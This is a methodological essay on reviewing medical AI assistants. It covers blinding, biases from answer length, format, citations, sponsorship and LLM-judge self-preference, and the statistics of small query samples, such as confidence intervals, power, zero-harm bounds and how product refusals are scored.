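Expert review assumes that the reviewer can recognise a good answer, which becomes harder as assistants' knowledge exceeds any one specialist's. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), language models and experts from several specialties answered the same questions about research on microbes that may cause cancer. The models' long answers resembled an individual expert's as closely as the experts' answers resembled each other. They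 matched the combined points of three experts better than they matched any one expert's answer, possibly because the models drew on several specialties at once.

A single reviewer reading such an answer will find correct points they would not have thought of, and must decide whether each one is correct or made up. One of the bariatric answers mentions that some protocols include a 24-hour urine calcium test to assess the risk of kidney stones. A surgeon who has never ordered this test might mark it as irrelevant, while a more trusting colleague might accept it without checking. Both ratings would be limited by what the reviewer knows, so a correct addition and a false one could receive the same score.

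Singhal and colleagues conclude that reviewers need to be more specialised as models approach human performance. Narrower specialists help with difficult questions inside one field, but may be less able to judge an answer that crosses into another. A mixed panel can cover more of the answer if each member rates only the parts they know, as the physicists and physicians did in the radiology study. Reviewers also need time to look up unfamiliar claims, and permission to abstain when they can't judge them, as the physicians in MedQADE had.

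## Which biases does blinding remove, and which remain?

Blinding is worthwhile only if knowing who wrote a text changes how people rate it. Researchers can test this by showing people the same text under different names.

### How much a name changes a rating

In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), Haverals and Martin used passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau, who retold one anecdote about a bus ride in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own versions in 30 of those styles, and 556 people chose which passage in each pair matched the style better. Without labels, they chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time. With correct labels this fell to 47.8%, and with the labels swapped it rose to 61.5%. The passages were the same each time, so swapping the labels alone moved the result by 13.7 percentage points. When 13 language models did the same task, the labels moved their choices by 34.3 points.

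The effect also occurs with medical advice. In the first experiment of *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, about 1,050 people rated advice as more reliable and more empathic when its label named a human author instead of an AI. The differences were a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. The label did not affect how easy they found the advice to understand.

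The effect of naming an answer's author varies widely in size and direction. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians rated diagnostic advice higher when the label named an AI than when it named a radiologist. *Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable effect on ratings of short stories. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people trusted advice more under a nurse's name, but whether the advice seemed intuitive mattered more. Because of this variation, organisers can't simply subtract the effect afterwards, so hiding the name is safer.

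Brand names may themselves affect judges' scores. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) gave three LLM judges texts under true and false model names. Claude's score fell from 60% under its own name to 18% under Gemini's. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) points out that such shifts could reflect a model's reputation as well as self-preference.

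To measure how a product's name affects specialists' ratings, a study would need ratings of the same answers with and without the name. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* came close. Its physicians rated answers from OpenEvidence and two OpenAI models, first knowing the source and later blinded. But the blinded round used different questions, so a change in the ratings could have come from the questions rather than the blinding.

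### Can reviewers recognise the system anyway?

Hiding a model's name works only if reviewers can't infer it from the text. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained software to tell which of five chat models had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. With four smaller open models, it was right 96.3% of the time. Accuracy fell to 93.0% when those models had to write a single short paragraph, and to 91.4% when they had to write plain text without lists or bold type. Removing the formatting therefore leaves many clues in the wording.

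The software learned from about 10,000 texts per model, far more than any physician will read. But a physician in the NYU review saw about 25 answers from each system, which may be enough to notice a habit such as ending with a summary.

Several studies have asked reviewers to guess whether a person or an AI wrote each text. In *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*, which used 50 questions about radiation oncology, physicians correctly identified 72% of the model's answers and 78% of the clinicians' answers. They recognised clinicians' answers less often as the answers got longer. Therapists and users in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) also scored well above chance. In *Confidence without consensus?*, reviewers of urology abstracts recognised only 49.3% of those written by AI.

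Researchers on medical trials score such guesses with a blinding index. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, compare three of them. The Bang index is the easiest to apply to AI reviews, and it has a separate value for each source:

Bang index = share of correct guesses − share of wrong guesses

"Don't know" answers count as neither correct nor wrong but are included in the total. A value of 0 means that correct and wrong guesses balance, 1 means that everyone guessed correctly, and −1 means that everyone guessed wrongly. By a common rule of thumb, values between −0.2 and 0.2 indicate successful blinding.

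In one trial that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues analysed, cardiologists guessed whether an AI or a sonographer had made the initial interpretation of a scan. For the AI's 1,740 interpretations, they guessed correctly 557 times, guessed wrongly 427 times and said they didn't know 756 times. The index was (557 − 427) / 1,740 = 0.07. For the sonographers' interpretations it was 0.09, so the blinding worked well.

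The radiation oncology figures give a very different result. If all the other guesses were wrong, the index is 0.72 − 0.28 = 0.44 for the model's answers and 0.78 − 0.22 = 0.56 for the clinicians' answers. Most of those reviewers were not effectively blinded. For the urology abstracts, excluding the few "unsure" verdicts, the index is −0.01 for AI texts and 0.25 for human ones.

The index for one group can mislead when read alone. In an acupuncture trial, all 42 patients who received real treatment guessed correctly, for an index of 1. But 19 of the 21 who received sham treatment also thought it was real, for an index of −0.81. Nearly all patients in both groups believed they had received real treatment, so their beliefs could hardly explain a difference in results. Reviewers who assumed every answer came from ChatGPT would produce the same pattern.

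Correctly guessing which product an answer came from also doesn't prove that recognition changed the rating. A physician who considers OpenEvidence the best product may guess that the better answer came from OpenEvidence, and be right because OpenEvidence's answer was better. Guesses are still worth collecting because each takes only a few seconds. Reviewers should guess only after finishing all their ratings, so that they aren't prompted to look for clues while rating.

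Feng and colleagues do not report testing whether blinding worked, and the NYU team's correspondence with its referees doesn't mention such a test. According to *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, most randomised trials don't measure this either. In *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology*, the researchers removed model names and formatting, and no reviewer reported recognising a model. That is weaker evidence than asking every reviewer to guess the model, since people may not volunteer a suspicion.

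Organisers can also hide that AI is involved. For *AI in the Hot Seat*, a cardiologist edited seven models' answers to match the style of five physicians' answers, and the researchers told the 30 evaluators that they were comparing twelve trainees. This removes more clues, but it takes a specialist's time, misleads the evaluators and may change an answer's meaning.

### Length

Even blinded reviewers may prefer a longer answer, either because it contains more useful information or because it merely looks more thorough. Feng and colleagues separated the comparisons in which a system wrote the longer answer from those in which it wrote the shorter one. The table shows the win differences in percentage points.

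| System | Accuracy, longer | Accuracy, shorter | Completeness, longer | Completeness, shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +35.9 | +17.2 | +54.6 | +12.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +6.1 | −25.5 | +18.4 | −37.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +7.1 | −20.9 | +16.1 | −39.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | +2.1 | −23.2 | +29.2 | −41.4 |

Every system had a positive result on both dimensions when its answer was longer, although the accuracy figures for the three general-purpose models were not significantly different from zero. Only OpenEvidence also had a positive result when its answer was shorter.

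The effect of length on completeness is unsurprising, since a longer answer to the question about bariatric surgery can name more tests. Its effect on accuracy is more suspicious, because every extra statement is another chance to make a mistake. But the systems may have written more on questions they could answer well, so the table can't show how much of the effect is bias.

Length probably explains much of GPT-5.5's poor result, since its answer was usually the shorter one. If the cases where its answer was longer counted as much as those where it was shorter, its accuracy figure would be about −11, close to Gemini's −10 and Claude's −7. This estimate is rough because GPT-5.5 rarely wrote the longer answer. OpenEvidence would still be at about +27 with the same weighting. Its answers were similar in length to Claude's and Gemini's, so length doesn't explain its lead over them.

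LLM judges favour long answers too. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight models ranked eight answers to each of the 620 Real-POCQi questions. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places, after allowing for the model that wrote it, the judge and the answer's position in the list. The physicians compared answers in pairs, so these figures can't show whether the physicians or the models had the stronger preference for length.

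Reporting results separately for longer and shorter answers is easy, but it requires enough comparisons of each kind. Organisers can also set a word limit. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes* advised clinicians to write 150 to 250 words but set no limit for the AI, so differences in length could remain. A limit for every system would remove most of the difference, but reviewers would then be judging answers that users don't normally get.

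An editor could measure length bias by lengthening some answers without adding information. If reviewers then rated the longer versions as more accurate than the originals, the extra length would be the cause. This would require the editor's time and a second set of ratings.

### Format

The NYU team declined its referee's request to match the answers' length or format because it considered both part of each product. In the peer review file for *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, the team argued that a system should lose points if it writes so much that its answer becomes unclear. It also pointed out that hospitals can avoid a general-purpose model's standard interface by using its API, but that the clinical tools had no such alternative.

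These are good arguments if the review is meant to help a hospital choose a product. Physicians will have to read the answers as the product writes them, and they can easily miss a correct warning in a disorganised answer.

The referee's suggestion is better if the review is meant to show which system gives better medical advice. In the NYU review, the systems differed most on clarity, which depends heavily on layout, and least on correctness. But the design couldn't fully separate presentation from content, because a physician who struggles to follow an answer may overlook correct content and score it lower on completeness.

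The physicians' comments suggest that OpenEvidence's problem was structure more than length. It received many complaints about disorganised answers but only four about excessive length or text written for the wrong audience, the same number as GPT-5.2 and Claude.

The Real-POCQi review showed the answers in an identical display, which removed differences between the web pages but left each system's own wording, headings and lists.

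A review can answer both questions by showing some physicians the original answers and others a plain version. If a system's disadvantage disappears in the plain version, its developer should work on the layout. This design needs roughly twice as many ratings, or it gives less precise results for each version. The same test is cheap with LLM judges because a program can remove the formatting and the judge can grade both versions for a few cents.

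### Citations

Because citations can reveal which system wrote an answer, Feng and colleagues randomly assigned 100 physicians to see only the text and 49 to see the text with citations.

OpenEvidence did better on every dimension when reviewers could see its citations. Its win difference on verifiability rose from 26.2 to 59.7 points, as one would expect. Its win difference on completeness also rose, from 30.9 to 51.6 points, although citations add little to the advice itself.

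The rise in completeness has at least three possible explanations. Citations may have helped some physicians recognise OpenEvidence. They may also have made the answers look more thorough, even to physicians who did not recognise the product. The two groups also consisted of different physicians, although chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Asking physicians to guess the source after their last rating would have helped to distinguish the effect of recognition from that of seeming more thorough.

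Hiding citations also removes one of the main features of a clinical reference tool, and physicians must rate source quality without seeing the sources. Splitting the reviewers is therefore a sensible remedy, but only a third of them rated the version closest to the real product.

### Familiarity

A physician who reads one product's answers every day may come to see that style as normal. In the Real-POCQi review, OpenEvidence's accuracy win difference was 33.8 points among its users and 22.6 among non-users.

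The 11-point difference may overstate the effect of habit. Physicians whose questions suit OpenEvidence are more likely to use it, and they may prefer its answers for the same reason. Even among non-users, OpenEvidence came first on all five dimensions.

The remedy is to recruit physicians who use none of the products, or to report users and non-users separately. Non-users were harder to recruit. OpenEvidence emailed about 98 non-users for each one who completed the review, compared with 64 for users. As general-purpose assistants become more common, physicians who don't use any assistant will be even harder to find.

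The closest equivalent in LLM judges is self-preference, and blinding does little to prevent it. On 200 questions with the model names hidden, the judges in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* ranked their own answers an average of 1.24 places higher than the other judges did. With the names visible, the figure was 1.15, so hiding them didn't reduce self-preference. By contrast, an older model, GPT-4o, showed little self-preference in *Question Answering on Patient Medical Records with Private Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) until the researchers told it which answer was its own. Hiding names is still a reasonable precaution, but using a judge from a company with no product in the comparison is better and costs little. That judge may have other biases.

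### Order and fatigue

With few comparisons, a random order may still put one system first more often by chance. Organisers can prevent this by showing each system equally often in each position, which takes only a little planning.

Fatigue is harder to balance. Each NYU physician rated an average of 150 answers on four scales and checked each answer for harmful content and for invented content, which comes to about 900 decisions. The Real-POCQi physicians compared only about ten pairs each, on five dimensions.

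If the answers appear in random order, tired reviewers will rate each system equally often. Their less careful ratings mostly add noise and make real differences harder to detect. But randomisation won't help if fatigue changes what reviewers value. A tired physician may skim, which favours answers that open with a clear summary, wherever they fall in the order. Feng and colleagues don't report whether verdicts changed as physicians worked through the survey.

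Short sessions reduce fatigue but require more reviewers. Repeating questions shows how consistent the reviewers are but leaves less time for new questions. In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues (2025) had three physicians rate the same answers again after two weeks, and about 17% of the ratings changed. These changes can't be attributed to fatigue alone, since people also change their minds when rested.

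LLM judges don't get tired, but the order of answers can affect them too. A developer can check for this by running every comparison a second time with the answers swapped, which doubles the cost but keeps it very low. The same check with physicians requires a second group, because the first has already read the answers.

### Sponsorship

Blinded reviewers can't favour a sponsor on purpose, but the sponsor may already have influenced which questions they see, what they rate and who was chosen to review. The Real-POCQi review, CLEVER and Doximity's comparisons each involved a company whose product was being tested, and in each case that product did best.

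| | Real-POCQi review | CLEVER | Doximity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor's product | OpenEvidence | Medical models from John Snow Labs | DoxGPT |
| Main competitors | Three general-purpose models | GPT-4o | OpenEvidence, ChatGPT and others |
| Reviewers blinded | Yes | Yes | No |
| Source of the questions | OpenEvidence's records and HealthBench | Cases that physicians wrote for the study | The reviewers' own practice |
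| Reviewers | Users and non-users of OpenEvidence | Physicians hired by the company | Doximity members new to DoxGPT |
| Who analysed the results | Outside researchers | A team mostly from the company | The company |

John Snow Labs sells language models for healthcare. Kocaman and colleagues compared its models with GPT-4o on 500 new cases and shuffled the answers. For summaries of patient records, physicians found the smaller John Snow Labs model more clinically relevant in 48% of cases and GPT-4o in 25%. The paper describes such results as a preference of up to "92% more often", since 48 is 92% more than 25, but the gap is 23 percentage points. On general medical questions, the smaller model was ahead by five points on factual accuracy but did not beat GPT-4o on clinical relevance.

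The company's influence is visible in the study's design. One of the three criteria was conciseness, and Kocaman and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have done well on it because the company had trained them to be brief. If the criterion had been completeness instead, that training might have hurt them. GPT-4o was also more than a year old when the paper appeared.

The paper calls the reviewers employees of the company in one passage and external contractors in another. It declares no conflicts of interest, although three of its four authors worked for John Snow Labs. Blinding does not resolve these problems, though they do not prove that the result is wrong.

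In Doximity's comparison, which ran between November 2025 and January 2026, physicians knew which product had written each answer because they typed their own questions into DoxGPT and another tool of their choice. They were paid, and all were trying DoxGPT for the first time. Some said they preferred it because it was faster or had no full-screen advertisements. These are legitimate reasons to choose a product, but a blind comparison of the text would have excluded them.

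Doximity's headline figure also exaggerates DoxGPT's lead over OpenEvidence. The company reports that DoxGPT gave the best answer in 61% of the 1,315 comparisons and OpenEvidence in 26%. But DoxGPT was in every comparison, while OpenEvidence was included only when a physician chose it. The alternatives together won about 39%, so DoxGPT led them by about 22 points. The published figures don't show how DoxGPT did against OpenEvidence alone.

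OpenEvidence came first in the review it helped to run, but behind DoxGPT in Doximity's review. The competitors and methods differed, so both results could be correct. Three studies are too few to estimate how much sponsorship usually changes a result.

Automated evaluation also involves a conflict of interest when a company tests its own models, as OpenAI does with HealthBench. The company can try dozens of judges, prompts and rubrics for a few dollars each and publish the most favourable combination. Repeating a physician review until it gives the desired result would be much more expensive.

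The most complete remedy is for an outside group to run the whole review, but this requires independent funding and often the cooperation of companies whose assistants may lose the comparison. A cheaper option is to fix the plan in advance and release all the data, as Feng and colleagues did, although others still can't see which questions the sponsor left out.

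## What can a review of one hundred queries establish?

The result of even an unsponsored, perfectly blinded review would change somewhat with a different hundred queries. A hundred queries are enough to show that one assistant is much better than another, but too few to rank close competitors or to rule out a dangerous mistake that occurs once in two hundred answers.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. This fits a hospital's interest in how an assistant will handle the thousands of queries its physicians will type next year. The 100 queries in the review matter only as a sample of those.

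### The precision of a percentage

If physicians judge each of n answers as acceptable or not, the share they accept, p, has a standard error of

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. If physicians accept 50 of 100 answers, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, so the interval runs from about 40% to 60%. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many queries.

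Results for subgroups are much less precise. If ten of the queries concern cardiology and physicians accept five of those answers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 76%. The Real-POCQi review covers 620 queries across 30 specialties, an average of about 21 each, and Feng and colleagues warn against relying on their data for any single specialty.

The usual interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) checked how well this works for small samples by simulating thousands of tests with known true success rates. With 100 questions, intervals labelled 95% contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

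The formula fails most clearly near 0% and 100%, where safety results usually lie. If physicians accept all 100 answers, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width, as if the next answer could not possibly be bad. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval instead:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The Wilson score interval contains every true rate that is reasonably compatible with the observed result. The calculation uses the standard error for each candidate rate instead of the one for the observed rate.

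| Acceptable answers out of 100 | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40.2% to 59.8% | 40.4% to 59.6% |
| 90 | 84.1% to 95.9% | 82.6% to 94.5% |
| 98 | 95.3% to 100.7% | 93.0% to 99.4% |
| 100 | 100% to 100% | 96.3% to 100% |

A Bayesian interval works about as well. The simplest version starts by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After S acceptable answers out of n, the rate follows a Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S) distribution, and the middle 95% of that distribution is the interval. For 98 acceptable answers out of 100, this interval also runs from 93.0% to 99.4%.

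Miller recommends the usual formula, but mainly for evaluations with many questions. With only 100 queries, the choice of formula matters if the review finds two bad answers or none, but hardly matters if the result is near 50%.

### Telling two systems apart

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a difference that really exists. In a pairwise comparison without ties, two equally good systems would each win 50% of the time. To detect a true win rate of p four times in five, while raising a false alarm only 5% of the time, a review needs about

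n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

| True win rate | Untied comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 64% | 98 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |

With 100 untied comparisons, a review can reliably detect a win rate of about 64%. It would miss a true rate of 60% about half the time.

Small studies also exaggerate the differences they find. With 100 comparisons, a system needs at least 61 wins for the result to be significant in an exact test. If its true win rate is 55%, any significant result in its favour will put it at least 11 points above 50%, more than twice its real advantage of 5 points.

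Ties reduce the number of useful comparisons. In the Real-POCQi review, physicians preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 on accuracy in 45.0% of comparisons, preferred GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, and called the remaining 40.3% about equal. OpenEvidence won about three quarters of the untied comparisons, a lead large enough that 47 comparisons, including ties, would usually detect it. Gemini beat Claude in 28.5% of comparisons and lost in 26.4%. If those were the true rates, detecting Gemini's lead would take nearly 10,000 comparisons. A buyer has little reason to pay for that many, since such a small difference would hardly matter in use.

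When reviewers score answers one at a time, giving every system the same queries increases power. Some queries are hard for every system, and taking the difference between two systems' scores on each query removes much of that shared difficulty:

variance of the average difference = (variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance) / n

If physicians accept 80 of system A's answers and 70 of system B's on the same 100 queries, an unpaired analysis gives A a lead of 10 points, with an interval from −2 to 22, so the systems might be equally good. But if both systems succeeded on 68 queries, only A on 12, only B on 2 and neither on 18, a paired analysis gives an interval from 3 to 17 points. An exact test on the 14 queries where the systems differed gives a p-value of 0.013, so two equally good systems would produce a split at least this uneven in about one of every 77 reviews.

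Miller uses the paired formula to estimate that a new benchmark needs 969 questions to detect a difference of three percentage points 80% of the time. He uses a variance of 1/9, but his stated assumptions, uniformly distributed scores with a correlation of 0.5, give a variance of 1/12 and about 727 questions. Under those assumptions, a review of 100 questions can detect a difference of about eight points at the same 80% rate.

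Reviews of this size have been common for years. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) reports that the median human evaluation of computer-written text used 100 items, and warns that typical designs miss small differences. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) estimated the statistical power of human ratings of news summaries, which is the probability that they detect a real difference between systems. For two systems with slightly different automatic scores, the power was about 0.20 with 100 summaries and about 0.50 with 500.

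### No harmful answers in one hundred

If an assistant gives harmful answers to a share h of all queries, the probability that a review of n queries includes no harmful answers is (1 − h)^n. With h at 3% and 100 queries, this is 0.97^100, or about 0.05. A review of 100 queries that finds no harmful answers therefore rules out only rates above about 3%, with 95% confidence. The Wilson interval in the table above extends to 3.7% because it is two-sided and leaves a smaller chance of error at the upper end.

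This upper bound is approximately 3/n. Ruling out a harm rate above 1% takes about 300 queries without a harmful answer, and ruling out one above 0.1% takes about 3,000. If an assistant gave no harmful answers in a review of 100 queries, a hospital whose physicians send it 10,000 queries a month could still receive up to 300 harmful answers a month.

This calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful answer. If they catch only half of them, the bound roughly doubles, to 6%.

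### Why more ratings are not more queries

The NYU review has 1,800 sets of ratings, but only 300 for each system, three for each of its 100 answers. Treating all 1,800 as independent results would understate the margin of error around a 50% rate, giving 2.3 points instead of the about 10 points for 100 answers.

Three ratings of one answer contain less information than ratings of three different answers, because they share whatever is good or bad about that answer. The effective sample size takes this into account:

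effective sample size = nk / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here n is the number of queries, k the number of raters per query and r the correlation between ratings of the same answer. If raters always agree, r is 1 and the effective sample size is n, so extra raters add no information. If their ratings of the same answer are unrelated, r is 0 and the effective sample size is nk, the total number of ratings.

The NYU physicians agreed on single answers only slightly more than they would by chance, which suggests an r of around 0.15. The effective sample size for each system is then 300 / 1.3, or 231, so 100 queries with three raters each give an average score about as precise as 231 queries with one rater each. The table shows other ways of dividing 300 ratings among queries.

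| Design | Effective size if r = 0.15 | Effective size if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 queries, 1 rater each | 300 | 300 |
| 150 queries, 2 raters each | 261 | 200 |
| 100 queries, 3 raters each | 231 | 150 |
| 50 queries, 6 raters each | 171 | 86 |

Collecting more ratings of the same answers doesn't improve the bound on rare harm the way adding queries does. Three physicians who read the same 100 answers may catch more of the harmful ones than one physician would, but they can't find a dangerous answer to a query that isn't in the sample.

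Queries can also overlap. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly drew sets of 100 mathematics problems and measured how much a model's score varied. The standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 when ten templates supplied ten variants each. In a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for this grouping tripled the standard error.

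Clinical queries probably overlap less than variants of one mathematics problem, but a few enthusiastic users can write much of a hospital's query log. If ten clinicians wrote ten queries each, and scores on queries by the same clinician had a correlation of 0.1 with each other, the 100 queries would be equivalent to 100 / 1.9, or about 53, independent queries. The NYU team did not tell its referees how many clinicians had written its queries.

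### When to add raters and when to add queries

If both cost the same, rating new queries always gives a better estimate of a system's average score than rating the same queries again. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, found that judging each summary once ranked systems more reliably than judging fewer summaries several times on the same budget. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) likewise found that studies with one rating per document gave more stable rankings than studies with two ratings for each of half as many documents.

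But a new query often costs more than another rating. Someone has to remove patients' details, put the query to every system and, for tools without programmed access, copy the answers by hand. If a new query costs c times as much as one rating, the most efficient number of raters per query is about

k = √(c × (1 − r) / r)

When r is 0.15, this gives 2.4 raters if c is 1 and 4.8 if c is 4. When raters agree more closely and r is 0.5, it gives 1 and 2 for the same values of c. By this calculation, three raters per answer was a sensible choice for the NYU review, because its physicians disagreed so much and its team had to type queries into the clinical tools by hand.

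Unlike Steen and Markert, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) concludes that fewer items with more responses each can make results more reproducible, even with fewer responses in total. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) also favours more responses per item, combined with measures that are sensitive to the whole distribution of ratings. Different purposes probably explain much of the conflict. A study needs many opinions about the same answer if it measures how those opinions vary, but not if it only ranks systems by their average scores.

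A hospital that wants to decide whether a particular answer is safe should therefore add raters. If it wants to compare products, look for rare failures or report results by specialty, it should add queries. In either case, some answers need at least two ratings so that the hospital can measure agreement between raters.

An assistant can answer the same question differently each time, so asking it again makes the average score more precise, but with the same diminishing returns. In an example from Miller, scoring two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance of the average by a third, and scoring four reduces it by half. No number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds in this example, because the rest of the variance comes from the choice of questions.

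### What twelve physicians can represent

The effective sample size above does not account for a second kind of grouping, in which each physician's tastes influence all of that physician's ratings. More queries would measure the twelve physicians' preferences more precisely, but learning how typical those preferences are would require more physicians.

Steen and Markert simulated this problem with 100 documents, three judgements per summary and equally good systems. Standard tests that ignored which person had made each judgement found false differences up to eight times as often as the intended 5%. These false differences became more common as fewer people made the judgements.

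According to the *Peer Review File*, the NYU team's main regression included a separate term for each physician, which removes the effect of differences in strictness. These terms don't account for a physician's preference for one system, such as a preference for OpenEvidence's style. Steen and Markert recommend a model that also lets raters differ in which system they prefer and treats the raters as a sample from a larger group.

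If the gap physicians see between Gemini and OpenEvidence varies among them with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the margin of error with twelve physicians is 2.20 × 0.3 / √12, or about 0.19 points, however many queries they rate. (The multiplier is 2.20 instead of 1.96 because the group is small.) Forty physicians would halve that margin.

All twelve physicians preferred the general-purpose models to the clinical tools, which is strong evidence. By the same zero-event calculation, however, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar physicians who would disagree is 22%. That bound assumes the twelve were a random sample, but Feng and colleagues report that they came from a single institution.

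The Real-POCQi review used 149 physicians, so individual tastes affect it less. Feng and colleagues calculated its main intervals by resampling the questions, but they also ran a second analysis that resampled the physicians. OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy barely changed, from 24.7 points (18.4 to 30.8) to 24.6 (18.4 to 30.7). Claude's figure fell from −1.5 to −7.5, which resampling alone can't cause. A likely reason is that the second analysis didn't correct for OpenEvidence appearing more often in the comparisons, which gave Claude a stronger average opponent.

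### What the NYU scores settle

Gemini's average score was 0.38 points above OpenEvidence's. If a physician's overall scores for a system's answers have a standard deviation of about 0.55, an effective sample size of 231 gives each average a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × 0.55 / √231, or about 0.07 points. The margin for the difference between two averages is about 0.10 points, or less if the two systems tend to score low on the same queries. The 0.38-point gap is almost four times that margin and twice the 0.19 points that the choice of physicians might add.

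Six systems form 15 pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level would often produce at least one false difference. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that claims about rankings need both pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons. The simplest correction divides 5% by 15, which widens the NYU margin from 0.10 to about 0.15. The smallest gap between a general-purpose model and one of the other three systems is 0.25, between Claude and Google's AI Overview, so the two tiers remain separate.

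One hundred queries give much weaker evidence for the order within each tier. Gemini led GPT-5.2 by 0.08 points, and GPT-5.2 led Claude by 0.02. On the same assumptions, and without the benefit of pairing, a review would need about 320 queries to detect the 0.08 difference reliably and more than 5,000 to detect the 0.02 difference. A hospital choosing among these three models should decide on price, privacy or speed rather than these differences.

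Older simulations suggest more caution about these margins. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) used ratings of earlier language systems to estimate the power of a common design, 100 items with three raters each. When ratings varied a lot, the design reliably detected only differences of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.6 points on the NYU scale. Even when ratings varied little, it missed differences of 0.05, or 0.15 points. The gap between Gemini and OpenEvidence is between 0.15 and 0.6 points, so whether such a design could reliably detect it depends on how much the NYU ratings varied. The twelve matching rankings suggest that they varied little enough.

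The review provides weaker evidence about general-purpose models and clinical tools as categories, because it tested only three of the former and two of the latter. More queries would not enlarge that sample of five products. If the category made no difference, the three general-purpose models would still take the top three places one time in ten. A referee objected that the first version drew conclusions about the categories from so few systems. The team accepted the objection and removed its grouped analysis, but the published title still makes a claim about both categories.

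The safety result is weaker still. The team used Cochran's Q, which tests whether several systems have different rates of a yes-or-no outcome on the same queries, and found no significant difference in harmful content (Q = 4.00, p = 0.55). Two harmful answers among the 600, from different systems and to different queries, would produce this value, although other patterns could too. With so few harmful answers, the test has little chance of finding a difference. If one system gave harmful answers to 1% of queries and another to 5%, a review of 100 queries would detect the difference only about one time in five.

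To show that two systems are equally safe, researchers need an equivalence test. They decide in advance how large a difference they would tolerate, then check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such limits to check whether a model's behaviour has changed. If two assistants each give harmful answers to 1% of queries, showing that their rates differ by less than one percentage point would take about 1,700 queries.

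### Refusals and missing ratings

UpToDate Expert AI refused 19 of the 100 NYU queries. Its average of 3.17 covers only the 81 queries it answered. If each refusal counted as the lowest score, its average would be

(81 × 3.17 + 19 × 1) / 100 = 2.76

Google's AI Overview refused six queries, and the same calculation lowers its average from 3.27 to 3.13. UpToDate then trails it by 0.38 points, up from 0.10, which was about the margin of error. How refusals are scored therefore affects UpToDate's result as much as choosing between Gemini and OpenEvidence affects a buyer's result.

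Giving a refusal the lowest score may be too harsh, because a physician who gets no answer loses only a few seconds before looking elsewhere, but may act on a wrong answer. Leaving refusals out is too generous, because a product could get a higher average by answering only easy questions. Comparing all six systems on the 81 queries that UpToDate answered would be a fairer test of its content, but would hide that it often gives no answer.

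The clearest solution is to report the refusal rate next to the average score, and to recalculate the average with refusals scored at the bottom of the scale. With 19 refusals in 100 queries, the Wilson interval for UpToDate's refusal rate runs from 13% to 28%. Refusals also weaken the evidence on safety because they leave fewer answers to review. If none of the 81 answers was harmful, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers would be 3.6%, compared with 3% for 100 answers.

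Ratings can be missing too. Physicians in the Real-POCQi review could stop partway through, and Feng and colleagues kept the comparisons they had completed. Because the systems in each comparison were chosen at random, a physician who ran out of time would affect all the systems about equally. But if a physician gave up because a particular system's answers were tedious, that system would lose some of its worst ratings. Organisers can check for this by comparing how often each system was on screen when physicians stopped.

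### When the queries are not representative

Every interval in these calculations assumes that the queries are a random sample of the ones that matter. If they aren't, a larger sample will narrow the interval without correcting the sampling bias.

Suppose a product wins 60% of comparisons on quick look-ups and 40% on complex cases. In a hospital where half the queries are of each kind, its true win rate is 50%. If the review draws its queries from a log in which 80% are look-ups, the expected win rate is 56%. With 100 queries, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 66% and includes the true value. With 10,000, it runs from about 55% to 57%, so the hospital would wrongly conclude that the product has an advantage.

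The seven million queries behind the Real-POCQi review all came from one product in one week, so the size of the log doesn't make the sample representative of other products or periods. The review also sampled the same number of queries from each specialty, so the sample doesn't match even that product's mix of specialties.

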